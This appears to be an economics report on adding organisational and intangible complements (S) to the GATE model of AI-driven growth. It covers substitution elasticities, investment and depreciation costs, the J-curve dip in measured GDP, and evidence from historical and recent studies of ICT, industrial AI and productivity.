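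This approach has two technical drawbacks. First, E is a kind of average of X and S, so it exceeds X whenever S does. A firm cannot use more AI labour than it has, so the modeller would have to cap E at X. Second, Epoch AI warns that *GATE*'s method of finding the best investment plan can become unstable when tasks are nearly perfect complements, and a very low elasticity between X and S would probably cause the same problem.

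### S as a ceiling on automated tasks

S could instead determine how many of the tasks that AI can do firms have actually handed over. The automated share in *GATE* would become

f(used) = the smaller of f(capable) and h(S)

where h(S) is the share of tasks that firms have reorganised for AI. Within those tasks AI works at full strength, and elsewhere it does nothing. This suits cases where a missing preparation blocks the work entirely, as when a hospital has no digital records for an AI system to read.

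Even unlimited AI labour would then have a limited effect, because people would have to do the remaining tasks. With *GATE*'s default ρ, and with people free to concentrate on those tasks, the highest possible output relative to an economy without automation is

(1 − f)^(−1.65)

if physical capital stays the same. When firms have reorganised 30% of tasks, output can be at most 1.8 times its original level. The limit is 3.1 times at 50% and about 45 times at 90%. A simulation of this kind would be very sensitive to the last few tasks that firms reorganised, and these might well be the hardest.

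A ceiling on tasks also changes how a modeller should interpret the data. Epoch AI chose an initial automated share of 10% partly to make the model match the actual share of world output spent on computing. But that spending depends on the tasks firms give to computers. If AI can already do more than firms have prepared for, a modeller using this method would mistake firms' lack of preparation for a lack of AI capability. The modeller would need separate evidence of what AI can do, such as test results, and of how firms use it, such as company records.

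### S as a multiplier on productivity

The simplest option is to let S raise total factor productivity:

Y = A · S^γ · T^0.65 · K^0.35

where γ is a number that sets how strongly S affects output. This takes one extra term and leaves the rest of *GATE* alone. But if S is fixed, S^γ is a constant, and a tenfold increase in AI labour raises output by the same percentage whether S is large or small. Since *GATE*'s modellers set A so that the first year matches actual world output, the constant would simply disappear into A. A firm with poor procedures would produce less than a firm with good ones, but neither would ever run out of S. The multiplier would also raise the output of people who do not work with AI at all.

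A modeller could apply the multiplier to AI labour alone, so that firms with poor procedures use, say, a tenth of the AI labour they have. Ten times as much AI labour would then fully offset the loss. In *GATE*, where effective compute grows by many factors of ten, the loss would mean a delay of perhaps a few years. This approach also fails to describe the insurer, which gains nothing by renting more agents.

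Two of the three options, the partner with an elasticity below one and the ceiling on tasks, can stop additional AI labour from raising output much. The ceiling is easier to explain, but the partner form allows for firms that get partial results from imperfect preparation, which is probably more common.

### A precedent from the computer era

Macroeconomists have already used complementary capital of this kind to study computers. In *The Case of the Missing Productivity Growth*, Basu, Fernald and colleagues (2003) asked why productivity growth accelerated after 1995 in the United States but not in the United Kingdom, although both countries invested heavily in information and communications technology (ICT). They proposed that computers need complementary organisational capital that statisticians do not measure. Britain's investment boom came later, so its firms might still have been investing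 in reorganisation when American firms were already benefiting from it.

As nobody could observe the complementary capital, they inferred it from computers. Violante (2003), in a comment on *The Case of the Missing Productivity Growth*, gives a simplified version of the rule:

growth of complementary capital = growth of ICT capital + change in the relative price of ICT

This holds when the elasticity between the two kinds of capital is one, because firms then keep the values of the two in a constant ratio. If ICT capital grows by 30% while its price falls by 20%, its value rises by roughly 10%, and complementary capital grows by the same amount. At other elasticities, economists have to multiply the price change by the elasticity, σ. An elasticity of 0.5 would imply that complementary capital grew by about 20%, because firms would need more reorganisation to go with each additional computer.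 Economists therefore have to choose an elasticity before inferring how fast complementary capital grew.

According to Violante, Basu and colleagues' model needs an elasticity of one to have a balanced growth path, on which the economy grows steadily and the proportions between its parts stay stable. The value does not come from data. It is reasonable for studying long-run growth, but it means that complementary capital never caps output. Copying this part of the model into *GATE* would therefore slow growth without creating a bottleneck.

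The evidence for the model is mixed. In American industries, productivity grew faster where ICT capital had grown quickly in the 1980s and early 1990s. Once Basu and colleagues allowed for that earlier growth, productivity in the late 1990s appeared to grow more slowly where ICT use was rising fastest, as expected if reorganisation temporarily reduces output. *Information and Communications Technology as a General-Purpose Technology* (Basu and Fernald, 2006) again found American industry data consistent with delayed gains.

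In Britain, earlier ICT investment showed no such relationship with productivity growth. Productivity did grow more slowly where ICT investment was accelerating, which fits the theory. But ICT's overall effect between the first and second halves of the 1990s was positive, and *The Case of the Missing Productivity Growth* accepts that ICT therefore cannot explain the British slowdown. In a comment published with the paper by Basu and colleagues, Olivier Blanchard judged that the theory worked decently for the United States and extremely poorly for the United Kingdom. He also warned that productivity growth varies so much from year to year that five-year averages are an unreliable basis for comparing countries.

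Violante thought the industry comparison was weak because most industries adopt a widely useful technology at similar rates, which leaves little variation from which to estimate its effects. The same problem applies to AI. He instead calculated how much complementary capital would be needed to explain the whole difference between the two countries. When he inferred the growth of the American stock of this capital from share prices, the amount needed was 26% of output outside the ICT-producing industries. When he inferred it from computer investment, the amount was about 50%. He took a middle value of 35% of total output. Maintaining that stock would take a little under 6% of output a year if it depreciated by 16% annually.

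A modeller could use these figures as a rough guide to the size of S in the computer era, but they are based on the assumption that complementary capital accounts for the entire difference. Violante pointed to another cause, the British planning rules that had restricted large shops outside town centres. He estimated that these rules alone might explain more than 60% of the difference.

### How little is known about the elasticity

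None of these studies estimates the elasticity between computers and complementary capital, and no direct estimate seems to exist for S and AI labour. In *Productivity in the Slow Lane*, Wang and Pearson later used industry data to ask whether unmeasured ICT-related investment could explain both the acceleration in American productivity and the slowdown that followed. Studies like this can show whether hidden investment accompanies a technology, but a delay between investment and productivity is compatible with a wide range of elasticities.

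To set *GATE*'s default ρ, Epoch AI took a range of elasticities for the whole economy, from 0.45 to 0.87, and chose a value near the middle. Those estimates describe how easily capital can replace labour, but Epoch AI applied them to how easily one labour task can replace another. Using them for AI labour and S would take them even further from what they measure. If a modeller did so, with equal weights and S fixed at 1, the ceiling on usable AI services would be 1.8 times the starting level at the bottom of the range and about 103 times at the top. The lower ceiling would stop an AI boom almost immediately, while the higher one would hardly limit it for years.

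*GATE* has an optional input in fixed supply, such as land, whose elasticity of substitution with the other inputs is one and whose default weight is zero. Benzell and Fradkin proposed a related change, which was to make this input a close complement to the others. Benzell compared this to his own work on the scarce people who can implement AI, whose share of income should rise as AI becomes more abundant. He also recommended erring towards low elasticities in general, because a few inputs that are hard to replace can hold back production even if most are easy to replace.

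Economists could use the prediction about income shares to estimate the elasticity. In the worked example, S accounts for half of the value of usable AI services at the start. After a tenfold rise in AI labour, its share is 91% if the elasticity is 0.5, 50% if it is 1, and 24% if it is 2. If companies spent a growing share of their AI budgets on data, training and redesign as AI itself became cheaper, that would be evidence for an elasticity below 1. The evidence would be imperfect, because companies also spend heavily on reorganisation when they first build S.

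The right elasticity may also depend on the period. Within a year, the insurer can hardly replace missing supervisors with more agents, so a value near zero seems realistic. Over a decade, it could redesign the work or buy AI that needs less preparation, so the elasticity would be higher. Until someone measures it, a modeller would do better to run the simulation at several values, including at least one well below 1 and one at or above 1, than to choose a single default.

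## How fast the stock can grow and what it costs

If a simulation allows no substitution between intangible complements (S) and AI labour, usable AI services can grow only as fast as S. If firms already have more AI labour than they can use, raising usable services a hundredfold requires raising S a hundredfold, which takes about 17.6 years if S grows by 30% a year and about 6.6 years if it doubles every year. These figures are illustrative, as are the other examples below.

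A fixed delay would give a very different path, because the lag lengthens when S grows more slowly than AI labour. Suppose the two start at the same level, and AI labour then grows tenfold every year while S grows by 30%. AI labour reaches ten times its starting level after one year, and usable services reach that level after 8.8 years, a lag of 7.8 years. At a hundred times the starting level, the lag is 15.6 years.

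### What 30% growth costs

The rule for the insurer's stock also works for a whole economy. Each year the stock loses a share δ of its value and gains that year's intangible investment, J. If S is to grow at a rate g, then

J = (g + δ) · S

If the stock S depreciates by 20% a year, growing it by 30% a year requires annual investment equal to half the stock. If S is worth 20% of GDP, that investment is 10% of GDP. Doubling S every year would take 24% of GDP.

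For comparison, *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) puts the production of software, R&D, design, marketing and other business processes at about 10 to 15% of GDP. Growing S by 30% could therefore cost nearly as much as firms now invest in all intangibles. Some existing spending, such as training, could go towards S, so not all of the 10% would be new spending.

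The 10% is also only the first-year cost. If S grows by 30% a year and GDP grows more slowly, both S and the investment it needs rise relative to GDP.

| Time since start | Investment needed if GDP grows 3% a year (% of GDP) | Investment needed if GDP grows 20% a year (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 10 | 10 |
| 5 years | 32 | 15 |
| 10 years | 103 | 22 |
| 17.6 years | 595 | 41 |

Firms could not keep this up for even ten years in an economy growing at an ordinary pace. A hundredfold rise in 17.6 years is possible only if the economy grows extremely fast, if S becomes much cheaper to build (perhaps because AI does the work), or if S starts out very small. If S were worth 1% of GDP at the start, the first year's investment would be 0.5% of GDP. With GDP growing at 3%, investment would rise to about 5% of GDP after ten years and 30% after 17.6 years. The starting value matters as much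 as the growth rate, and it is hard to know because most of S never appears in the accounts.

### What counts as investment

J should include spending that continues to help a firm use AI for more than a year. At the insurer, J includes the wages of staff who merge the records, but not the rent for the agents, because that pays for AI labour.

Economists already estimate similar spending. *Intangible Capital and Modern Economies*, by Corrado, Haskel and colleagues, explains the methods behind EU KLEMS & INTANProd, a database that covers the European Union, Britain, the United States and Japan. National accounts record some intangibles, such as databases, but economists must estimate others themselves, including training and what INTANProd calls operating models. Global INTAN Invest's *Technical Report Quarterly Data* (2026) makes the same distinction for its quarterly figures.

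Corrado and colleagues count 80% of what firms pay management consultants as investment in operating models. For work that firms do themselves, they choose the relevant occupations and assume what share of those workers' time goes into building something lasting. For brands, they assume 15% for marketing managers and 50% for marketing professionals, then multiply the labour cost by 1.8 to allow for other inputs. Their estimates of in-house reorganisation depend on similar assumptions about managers' time, and the share of time spent on it would probably change if firms began to reorganise around AI.

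In these estimates, investment in training includes all spending on fees, trainers' wages and the wages of employees while they attend. The United States has no regular official survey of employers' spending on training, so the American figures start from a single government survey in 1995 and are extended with other data, including reports from a trade magazine. That survey covered formal training, so if a claims handler learns to check an agent's work by sitting beside a colleague, S rises but the estimate of J may not.

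### How quickly the stock loses value

Economists have even less evidence on depreciation than on investment. These are some of the rates they have used for parts of S or for similar capital:

| Type of capital | Yearly depreciation | Time until half the value is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Operating models (organisation and procedures) | 40% | 1.4 years |
| Training | 40% | 1.4 years |
| In-house software and databases | 33% | 1.7 years |
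| Complementary capital for computers | 16% | 4.0 years |

The first two rates come from Corrado and colleagues, and the last is the one Violante used in his comparison of Britain and America.

The 40% figure is a compromise that also appears in earlier American estimates, where it is the average of 60% for brands and 20% for R&D. The reasoning was that training has lasting effects on productivity, but firms must constantly revise their plans and structures, and they forget some of what they learned. This is plausible, but nobody measured how long a reorganisation stays useful.

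The evidence for the depreciation rate of databases is weaker still. The earlier American estimates based it on the government's assumption that software firms write for themselves lasts five years. EU KLEMS & INTANProd combines databases with software, so it doesn't give a separate rate for data. But a cleaned file of insurance policies could stay useful much longer than the program that reads it, or go out of date sooner if customers often change their cover.

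Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2023), in *EUKLEMS & INTANProd*, also assume that each depreciation rate is the same in every industry and every year. Under this assumption, a hospital's procedures lose value as quickly as an advertising agency's, however technology changes.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed depreciation rate. If the stock, S, depreciates by 40% a year instead of 20%, the first year of 30% growth costs 14% of GDP instead of 10%. In an economy growing by 3% a year, keeping S at 20% of GDP costs 8.6% of GDP instead of 4.6%. The insurer's $10 million a year would eventually support a stock of $25 million instead of $50 million.

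Faster depreciation also makes firms less willing to invest. At the insurer, each dollar of S adds 30 cents of output a year. With a 10% discount rate and 20% depreciation, that output has a present value of one dollar, so the investment just breaks even. If depreciation rises to 40%, the present value falls to 60 cents, and the insurer would invest only if each dollar of S added at least 50 cents a year.

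### When a new generation of AI arrives

Corrado and colleagues point out that intangibles lose value by becoming obsolete rather than by wearing out as machines do. A new generation of AI, for example, might make S less useful.

Some of the insurer's work would still be useful after this, such as the corrected policy records, which help any agent. But a checklist of the mistakes one generation of agents tends to make may be worthless for the next, and a procedure that splits each claim into ten small steps may only get in the way of an agent that can handle the whole claim.

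Suppose the insurer loses 10% of S each year because staff leave and policies change. If a new generation of AI arrives every year and makes a quarter of the remaining stock useless, total depreciation rises to 32.5%. With two generations a year, it rises to 49%. If these rates applied across an economy where S was worth 20% of GDP, the first year of 30% growth would cost 8% of GDP with no new generations, 12.5% with one a year and 16% with two.

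A modeller should therefore let δ rise with the speed of AI progress. Faster progress would then increase AI labour but also destroy some of the S that firms need to use it. For a time, usable AI services could grow more slowly than they would with slower progress. Firms that expected this might also put off reorganising until the technology settled. The effect would be weaker if new systems needed less preparation than old ones, because firms would lose some S but also need less of it.

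### Why firms cannot build the stock all at once

So far, the only obstacle to building S has been its price. A modeller could add adjustment costs by borrowing *GATE*'s formula for physical capital, so that investing J costs

J + a · J² / (2S)

With *a* equal to one year, as in *GATE*, adjustment costs would raise the first-year cost of 30% growth from 10% to 12.5% of GDP, and the cost of doubling S in that year from 24% to 38%. These costs are modest for steady growth but severe for rapid growth, so firms spread the work over more years. The formula also makes it impossibly expensive to build S from zero, so the simulation must begin with some S.

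Projects that take a minimum time have a different effect. Extra money can pay for more projects at once, but it cannot make any of them finish before the minimum. Suppose a record merger takes three years instead of one, and the firm pays for it at the start. The accumulation rule becomes

S(next year) = (1 − δ) · S(this year) + J(two years ago)

To keep S growing by 30% a year, firms must pay now for the additions they will need in three years, when the stock will be much larger. Paying this early raises the first year's cost from 10% to 17% of GDP. If S is to double every year, it raises that cost from 24% to 96% of GDP.

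Firms that foresee the need can start early and avoid some of the delay, but they can't make up the lost time if AI improves faster than they expected. A project designed around the current generation of AI may also finish after the next generation has arrived.

The number of people who can do the work may be the most important limit on how fast the stock can grow. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs describe a firm as a network of steps that turn inputs into output. They argue that very capable AI will require new paths through the network, and that building them will take skilled people away from current production. The change costs more in firms with many layers of production. Their argument is theoretical and does not include an estimate of how many people the work would need. The insurer would face the same problem, since the supervisors who are too busy to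 sign payments are probably the ones who know how to redesign the approvals.

With a fixed number of people building it, S grows quickly at first and then more slowly. If the insurer builds $10 million of S every year, its stock grows by 80% in the second year, 36% in the third, 21% in the fourth and 14% in the fifth. To keep the stock growing by 30% a year, the insurer would need 30% more people on the work each year, unless each person became more productive. At that rate, an economy that started with 2% of its workforce doing such work would need its entire workforce doing it within 15 years.

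More spending eases some of these limits more than others. It can offset depreciation and, at increasing expense, overcome adjustment costs. It does little to reduce a project's minimum length, and when skilled people are scarce, it mostly moves them from one firm to another. A model that combined all these limits in one adjustment-cost parameter might match the average speed of past reorganisations but would get the response to a sudden improvement in AI wrong.

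### Knowledge of the old technology

A firm may also be slow to reorganise because it is good at what it already does. *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy* (Atkeson and Kehoe 2006, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2007) builds a model of this and applies it to the spread of electricity in American factories.

In Atkeson and Kehoe's model, each new plant uses the best design available when it is built, and keeps that design for life. A manager must first spend a year preparing the plant, and cannot run another one during that time. Once the plant opens, its productivity changes at random from year to year, but tends to rise while the plant is young. Every year the owner compares the value of keeping the plant with the value of closing it and starting again with the latest design. Closing a plant destroys the knowledge built up there, which they call its organisation capital.

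Atkeson and Kehoe used the size of plants to estimate how much plants learn. In their model, a plant that learns becomes more productive and hires more workers until its output per worker falls back to the level of other plants. Learning therefore raises employment rather than output per worker. In American data for 1988, 20-year-old plants together employed more than seven times as many people as brand-new plants. Atkeson and Kehoe concluded that learning continues for at least 20 years, and that a typical surviving plant of that age is more productive than a new one with a better design.

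Atkeson and Kehoe then simulated plant designs suddenly starting to improve faster in 1869, enough to raise the long-run growth of output per hour from 1.6% to 3.3% a year. Growth took 50 years to rise by one percentage point. New designs took 46 years to account for half of output, close to the roughly 50 years that electric motors took to provide half of factories' mechanical power. When Atkeson and Kehoe removed learning from the model, growth rose by that much in five years and new designs reached half of output in four. Managers still needed a year to prepare each new plant in that version, so almost all of the delay came from the value of what old plants had learned.

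The model also explains why factories kept investing in steam. Steam's share of mechanical power rose from roughly 50% in 1869 to 80% in 1899, when electricity was already available. In the model, old plants keep learning, so they keep expanding. Atkeson and Kehoe point out that theories in which a lack of complementary inputs delays a new technology do not explain this large investment in the old one. The same criticism applies to a simulation that includes S but omits the knowledge that firms would give up.

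Electrification was slow partly because earlier progress had been slow. When plant designs improve slowly, owners keep their plants longer and learn more about them, so they have more to lose from the next change. In Atkeson and Kehoe's model, old plants' knowledge before electrification gave them 2.23 times the productivity of the newest design. If growth had already been 3.5% a year, the figure would have been only 1.17, and the transition would have been much faster. To make computers spread as slowly as electricity, Atkeson and Kehoe had to assume that over half of the workforce was in organisations with business practices more than 60 years old.

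An insurer that has spent decades perfecting human claims handling therefore has good reason to delay adopting AI. But if AI changes every year, firms will never learn much about any one generation, so switching to the next will be easier but they will get less out of each.

Bontadini and colleagues (2025) expect AI to raise productivity growth sooner than steam did, because it affects activities that are already large. Software production and delivery is about 4% of GDP in some economies. Steam engine production took about a century to reach that share. An existing software industry should help firms build some of S, but by Atkeson and Kehoe's reasoning, long experience with older systems could also make firms reluctant to switch.

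The model has limits as a guide to S. Its plants learn as they age, and owners cannot speed this up by spending more, whereas an insurer can pay for extra training. Atkeson and Kehoe also applied a 1988 learning pattern to factories of the 1870s. If plants grow partly for reasons other than learning, such as better access to credit, the model exaggerates the value of old knowledge. Atkeson and Kehoe accept the historians' view that technical progress accelerated in the late nineteenth century, but if it accelerated only decades later, there was no long delay to explain.

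Another company can also buy a plant and change how it is run, so the plant doesn't have to close. Schuh, Bloom and colleagues estimate that a ban on mergers and acquisitions would lower both GDP and the quality of management by about 15%. A simulation in which every firm must build all of its own S may therefore make S grow too slowly.

### How measured GDP would dip and recover

Firms give up current output to build S, so a simulation that includes S should show measured GDP falling before the gains arrive. Suppose GDP is 100 and S is worth 20. S depreciates by 20% a year, so firms spend 4 a year to maintain it. They then invest enough to make S grow by 30% a year for six years, after which they only maintain it. AI labour is plentiful, there are no adjustment costs, statisticians record none of the investment, and nothing else in the economy changes.

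| Year | S at start of year | Investment in S | Measured GDP if $1 of S adds 30 cents a year | Measured GDP if $1 of S adds 60 cents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 94 | 94 |
| 2 | 26 | 13 | 93 | 95 |
| 4 | 44 | 22 | 89 | 96 |
| 6 | 74 | 37 | 83 | 99 |
| 7 | 97 | 19 | 108 | 131 |

In the first year, measured GDP falls by 6% in both cases, because firms spend 6 more on S and the extra spending has not yet raised output. After that, the path of GDP depends on how much usable AI each dollar of S provides. While S is growing by 30%, firms spend 50 cents a year for every dollar of it. If that dollar adds only 30 cents of output, measured GDP keeps falling until the expansion ends, but if it adds 60 cents, GDP starts to recover in the second year. A severe shortage of S would therefore shorten the dip, because each addition would put a lot of idle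 AI labour to use.

The fall would probably be gentler in a real economy. Firms would increase their investment gradually, and growth from other sources would offset some of the fall, leaving a slowdown instead. Statisticians would also record part of the investment, such as new databases. If they recorded a third of it, the first-year fall would be about 4% instead of 6%. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that large adjustment costs deepen the fall.

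Profits should fall as well, because firms deduct most of this spending as an expense. In *Unmeasured Investment and the Puzzling US Boom in the 1990s*, McGrattan and Prescott (2010) found that corporate profits fell while output rose, and that workers moved into information technology and managerial occupations. McGrattan and Prescott took this as evidence of unusually high intangible investment, including "sweat" investment, the unpaid work that owners put into their businesses. Falling profits are only a rough check, because they can have other causes, such as rising wages.

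A simulation with a fixed delay would show no dip, because its firms give up nothing while they wait. A modeller who includes S should report output with and without the hidden investment, and compare only the figure without it to official GDP. In the sixth year of the 60-cent example, measured GDP is still slightly below its starting level, but output including the hidden investment has risen from 104 to 137.

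## What firm and national data show about the need for intangibles

If firms give up output to build intangible complements (S), their measured productivity should fall after they adopt AI and recover later. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found an early fall and some later growth in American manufacturing. It also found that older factories dropped useful working practices when they adopted AI. A simulation in which S changes only through investment and steady depreciation leaves out that loss.

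### AI and productivity in American factories

McElheran and colleagues, working with the US Census Bureau, used surveys of about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2017 and about 28,500 plants in 2021. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so "AI" here means machine vision, maintenance forecasting and similar industrial systems. By 2021 about 23% of plants used some AI, and on average it covered 8% of production. The researchers combined the managers' answers into an index of AI use and measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely plants vary.

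In the raw data, plants with more AI were more productive, but the advantage disappeared once McElheran and colleagues compared plants of similar size in the same industry. When they also controlled for management, skills and physical capital, a plant with one standard deviation more AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity. Plants that use AI also own more machinery, so a comparison that omits machinery overstates AI's contribution by including some of the machines' output. Omitting intangibles probably causes a similar error.

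This comparison may still understate the loss, because plants that expect to gain the most from AI are the most likely to adopt it. McElheran and colleagues therefore looked for an instrument, a variable that affects a plant's productivity only through its use of AI. They chose whether the plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to adoption, which about 12% of managers did. At otherwise similar plants whose managers did not, AI use was 0.083 standard deviations higher and value added was about 6% lower.

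If AI caused that whole difference, the 6% loss would compound about twelve times for a plant with one standard deviation more AI, for a total loss of 54%. After also accounting for physical capital, McElheran and colleagues estimate a TFP loss of about 44%. The same method gives a loss of about $11 million a year for the average plant, roughly its entire profit.

### Why the 44% loss is not an average

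An instrument can identify AI's effects only at plants that it induces to adopt AI. Plants that expect large gains will adopt it anyway and hire the experts they need, while plants with no use for AI will not adopt it however much their managers know. McElheran and colleagues estimate that the marginal adopters between these two groups make up about 3% of their sample.

These plants were badly placed to benefit from AI. They were 60% less likely than the average plant to be highly digitalised and 48% less likely to share a site with company headquarters, though 42% more likely to belong to a firm with several plants. McElheran and colleagues suggest that the plants had less data for training AI systems and less support from higher up in the firm. The 44% figure therefore applies to firms that adopted AI with little preparation. This fits the idea that AI needs S, but nobody measured how much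 S the plants had.

The size of the estimate also depends heavily on the instrument. Managers who named expertise as a barrier may have looked into AI more seriously than other managers, and they may run slightly better plants. If their plants were 1% more productive for that reason alone, the estimated loss of TFP would shrink from 44% to about 37%, because the method multiplies any such difference by twelve. McElheran and colleagues checked for this in small-batch workshops and single-plant firms, where the managers' answers did not predict AI use. The answers did not predict productivity there either, which is reassuring, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest direct effect.

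McElheran and colleagues also looked at changes within each firm between 2012 and 2017, assuming that hardly any firm used AI in 2012. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with about 2% lower productivity. This estimate doesn't rely on the instrument, but errors in measuring AI use probably make it too small. For modelling a typical adopter, a loss of 1% or 2% is a better starting point than 44%.

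### Recovery and the age of the firm

In the comparison between 2012 and 2017, the effect of AI was worse for older firms. The coefficients imply a gain of about 3% for a five-year-old firm, no effect at 13 years, a loss of 2% at 25 and a loss of 4% at 50. This pattern agrees with Atkeson and Kehoe's model of electrification, in which owners of long-established plants had the most knowledge to lose. Firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets also lost less than others.

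McElheran and colleagues followed the firms that used AI in 2017 and were still operating in 2021. For each additional standard deviation of AI use, employment grew 0.8% more over the four years, revenue 0.5% more and labour productivity 0.3% more. Employment in manufacturing as a whole fell 1.5% over the same period.

McElheran and colleagues read this as the rising part of the J-curve. But a gain of 0.3% recovers less than a fifth of an earlier loss of 2%, if the two estimates are comparable, so the average adopter was probably still below its starting point in 2021. They could not observe when each firm adopted AI, so they could not locate the turning point. They also warn that the growth estimates are probably too favourable, because firms that adopted AI and then failed are missing from them and the survivors may have been stronger to begin with.

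### When adoption destroys organisation capital

The loss at older plants came partly from changes in management. "Structured management practices" are routines such as setting production targets, reviewing performance figures and tracing faults to their causes. McElheran and colleagues cite a car factory where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers passed the lessons on to others doing the same job. Knowledge held in such routines is organisation capital as Babina, He and Jiang use the term, even though it needs almost no technology.

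At plants more than 25 years old, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use lowered the index of structured practices by 0.83 standard deviations. Fewer front-line workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues combined this drop with earlier estimates of how much such practices raise productivity, and calculated that abandoning them would cut TFP by about 32%. The total loss at older plants was 68%, so they attribute roughly half of it to the abandoned practices.

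An estimate of one half is at the upper end of what the numbers support. Percentage losses compound, so a plant that loses 32% of its productivity and then 53% of what remains is down by 68%. On a logarithmic scale, where such losses add up, the abandoned practices account for about 35% of the total. The April 2025 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* gave "roughly one-third". These estimates all use the same instrument, so they too apply to marginal adopters.

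Even at one third, the finding exposes a gap in the accumulation rule for S, in which using AI never damages anything a firm already has. A modeller could add a second stock, O, for organisation capital that supports the old way of working. As an illustration,

O(next year) = (1 − δ) · O(this year) + M − κ · W

where M is spending on maintaining the old practices, W is the amount of work the firm moves to AI that year, and κ is the amount of old organisation capital it loses for each unit of work it moves.

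The invented insurer could produce $100 million of claims services a year, but it gives up $10 million of that to build S. Suppose $9 million of the $100 million depends on old routines, such as a weekly meeting where handlers compare difficult files. When agents take over some of the claims, the insurer cancels the meetings and loses $3.6 million of output a year.

| | Without the loss of old routines ($ million) | With the loss of old routines ($ million) |
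|---|---|---|
| Measured output, year 1 | 90 | 86.4 |
| Measured output, year 2 | 93 | 89.4 |
| Measured output, long run | 105 | 101.4 |
| Year 1 output including hidden investment | 100 | 96.4 |

Without the loss, adding back the $10 million of hidden investment restores first-year output to $100 million. With the loss, output is still $3.6 million short after that correction, and the insurer gains no asset from the shortfall. A modeller who treated the whole $13.6 million fall in measured output as investment would overestimate the insurer's S and predict too strong a recovery.

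The insurer could have kept the meetings, so κ depends partly on how a firm introduces AI. Some old routines are worth losing because they only made sense when people did all the work. But the factories' productivity suffered, so they must have dropped some useful routines too.

### Real disruption and hidden investment

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had attributed the early fall in productivity largely to measurement error. McElheran and colleagues, who include Brynjolfsson, argue that the factories' losses also came from real disruption.

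The factories' ordinary records show some of the changes that came with AI use. With one standard deviation more AI use, the stock of half-finished goods rose by $2.9 million more than it otherwise would have. Many American factories try to keep such stocks low, so the rise suggests that managers were guarding against stoppages. The number of robots increased by about half, and employment fell by more than 40%. These figures come from the same instrument as the 44% figure, so their direction is more informative than their size.

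This is good evidence that disruption took place, but not of how much of the loss it caused. A plant can pile up half-finished goods while its engineers build something useful, and the surveys do not separate the hours people spend learning a new system from the hours they waste on it. The job cuts may be evidence against a large amount of hidden investment, since building S in-house takes staff time, although a plant could pay outside consultants instead.

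In a simulation, output that a firm gives up to build S comes back after the fall as usable AI services, but output lost to confusion does not. The firm could perhaps have avoided some of the loss from confusion by moving more slowly.

Looking only at plants that adopt AI also misses some of the benefits. Plants that used no AI had about 40% higher labour productivity when other plants in their firm used it. This figure is probably too high for ordinary firms, for the same reasons as before, but it suggests that a company can work out a procedure in one plant and copy it to others. If so, a firm with fifty plants needs less than fifty times as much S as a firm with one.

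### Which companies bought ChatGPT Enterprise

The factory surveys ended before chatbots arrived. *How Organizations Use AI* has newer data on American public companies that first bought ChatGPT Enterprise in their 2024 or 2025 financial years. It measures each company's accumulated spending as of 2021, so the purchase cannot have caused the spending.

Companies with twice the stock of past organisational (SG&A) spending per employee were 1.4 percentage points more likely to adopt in a given year. The difference was 0.6 points for software and 0.3 for R&D. These sizes mean little on their own, because OpenAI supplied data on only a random sample of its customers.

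The result for organisational spending is also fragile. Without technology companies and research-intensive industries, the association with SG&A spending halves and loses statistical significance. The association with software also loses significance, while the one with R&D remains. The smaller sample explains some of this, but part of the original pattern may arise because technology companies spend heavily on everything and buy AI early.

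Some companies counted as non-adopters may use a rival's product, which probably makes the differences look smaller than they are. OpenAI employed or paid everyone who wrote the study.

Such a correlation shows that better-prepared companies tend to buy AI sooner, but not that the preparation caused them to buy it. It is even weaker evidence about whether a shortage of S caps output, because well-prepared companies would have more reason to buy AI whether S is a bottleneck or merely helpful. In the earlier worked example, doubling S raised usable AI services by 21% even when AI labour could easily replace S.

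Buying AI is also different from using it productively. Among companies that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025, the amount of text it generated rose roughly fourfold by March 2026. Larger companies were more likely to adopt it, but used it less per employee. These figures measure how much AI labour companies use, but not how much of it contributes to production, and the study has no data on output or changes to working routines.

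### American productivity in 2026

National statistics measure output, but they don't separate AI's effect from other influences. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026), labour productivity in American business outside farming was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. In that quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle.

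Figures for single quarters are unreliable. That 4.9% was 3.6% in the preliminary estimate, and BLS first published the increase over the year as 2.1% in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

In a newspaper article summarised in Alex Imas's review *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (updated March 2026), Brynjolfsson argued that the productivity take-off was finally visible. He estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025 and described this as the start of the J-curve's "harvest phase". Economists disagree about how much of the growth comes from AI.

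In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They think the pickup in productivity probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, takes a position in between. In July 2026 he estimated that AI had added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019, as Feng (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Productivity grew 2.3% a year over that period instead of 1.5%, which left it about 5.4% higher than it would otherwise have been, so on Furman's estimate AI explains roughly a tenth of the improvement. In November, Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines*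 (2026) still described the signs as "debatable and not large".

Part of the growth may come from demand. Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that data-centre construction and the related rise in share prices had raised American GDP by about 0.6%. When firms meet extra demand with existing staff, output per hour rises for a while even if nobody works differently.

Labour productivity is also different from TFP, which is the quantity the J-curve formula corrects. Output per hour can rise just because workers have more equipment, and companies have been buying a lot of it. Feng quotes Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, who calculated that labour productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP. Using the 2026 figures available in July, he found that TFP had fallen. He did not yet have data for the strong third quarter, but labour productivity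 could keep growing faster than TFP for as long as investment stays high.

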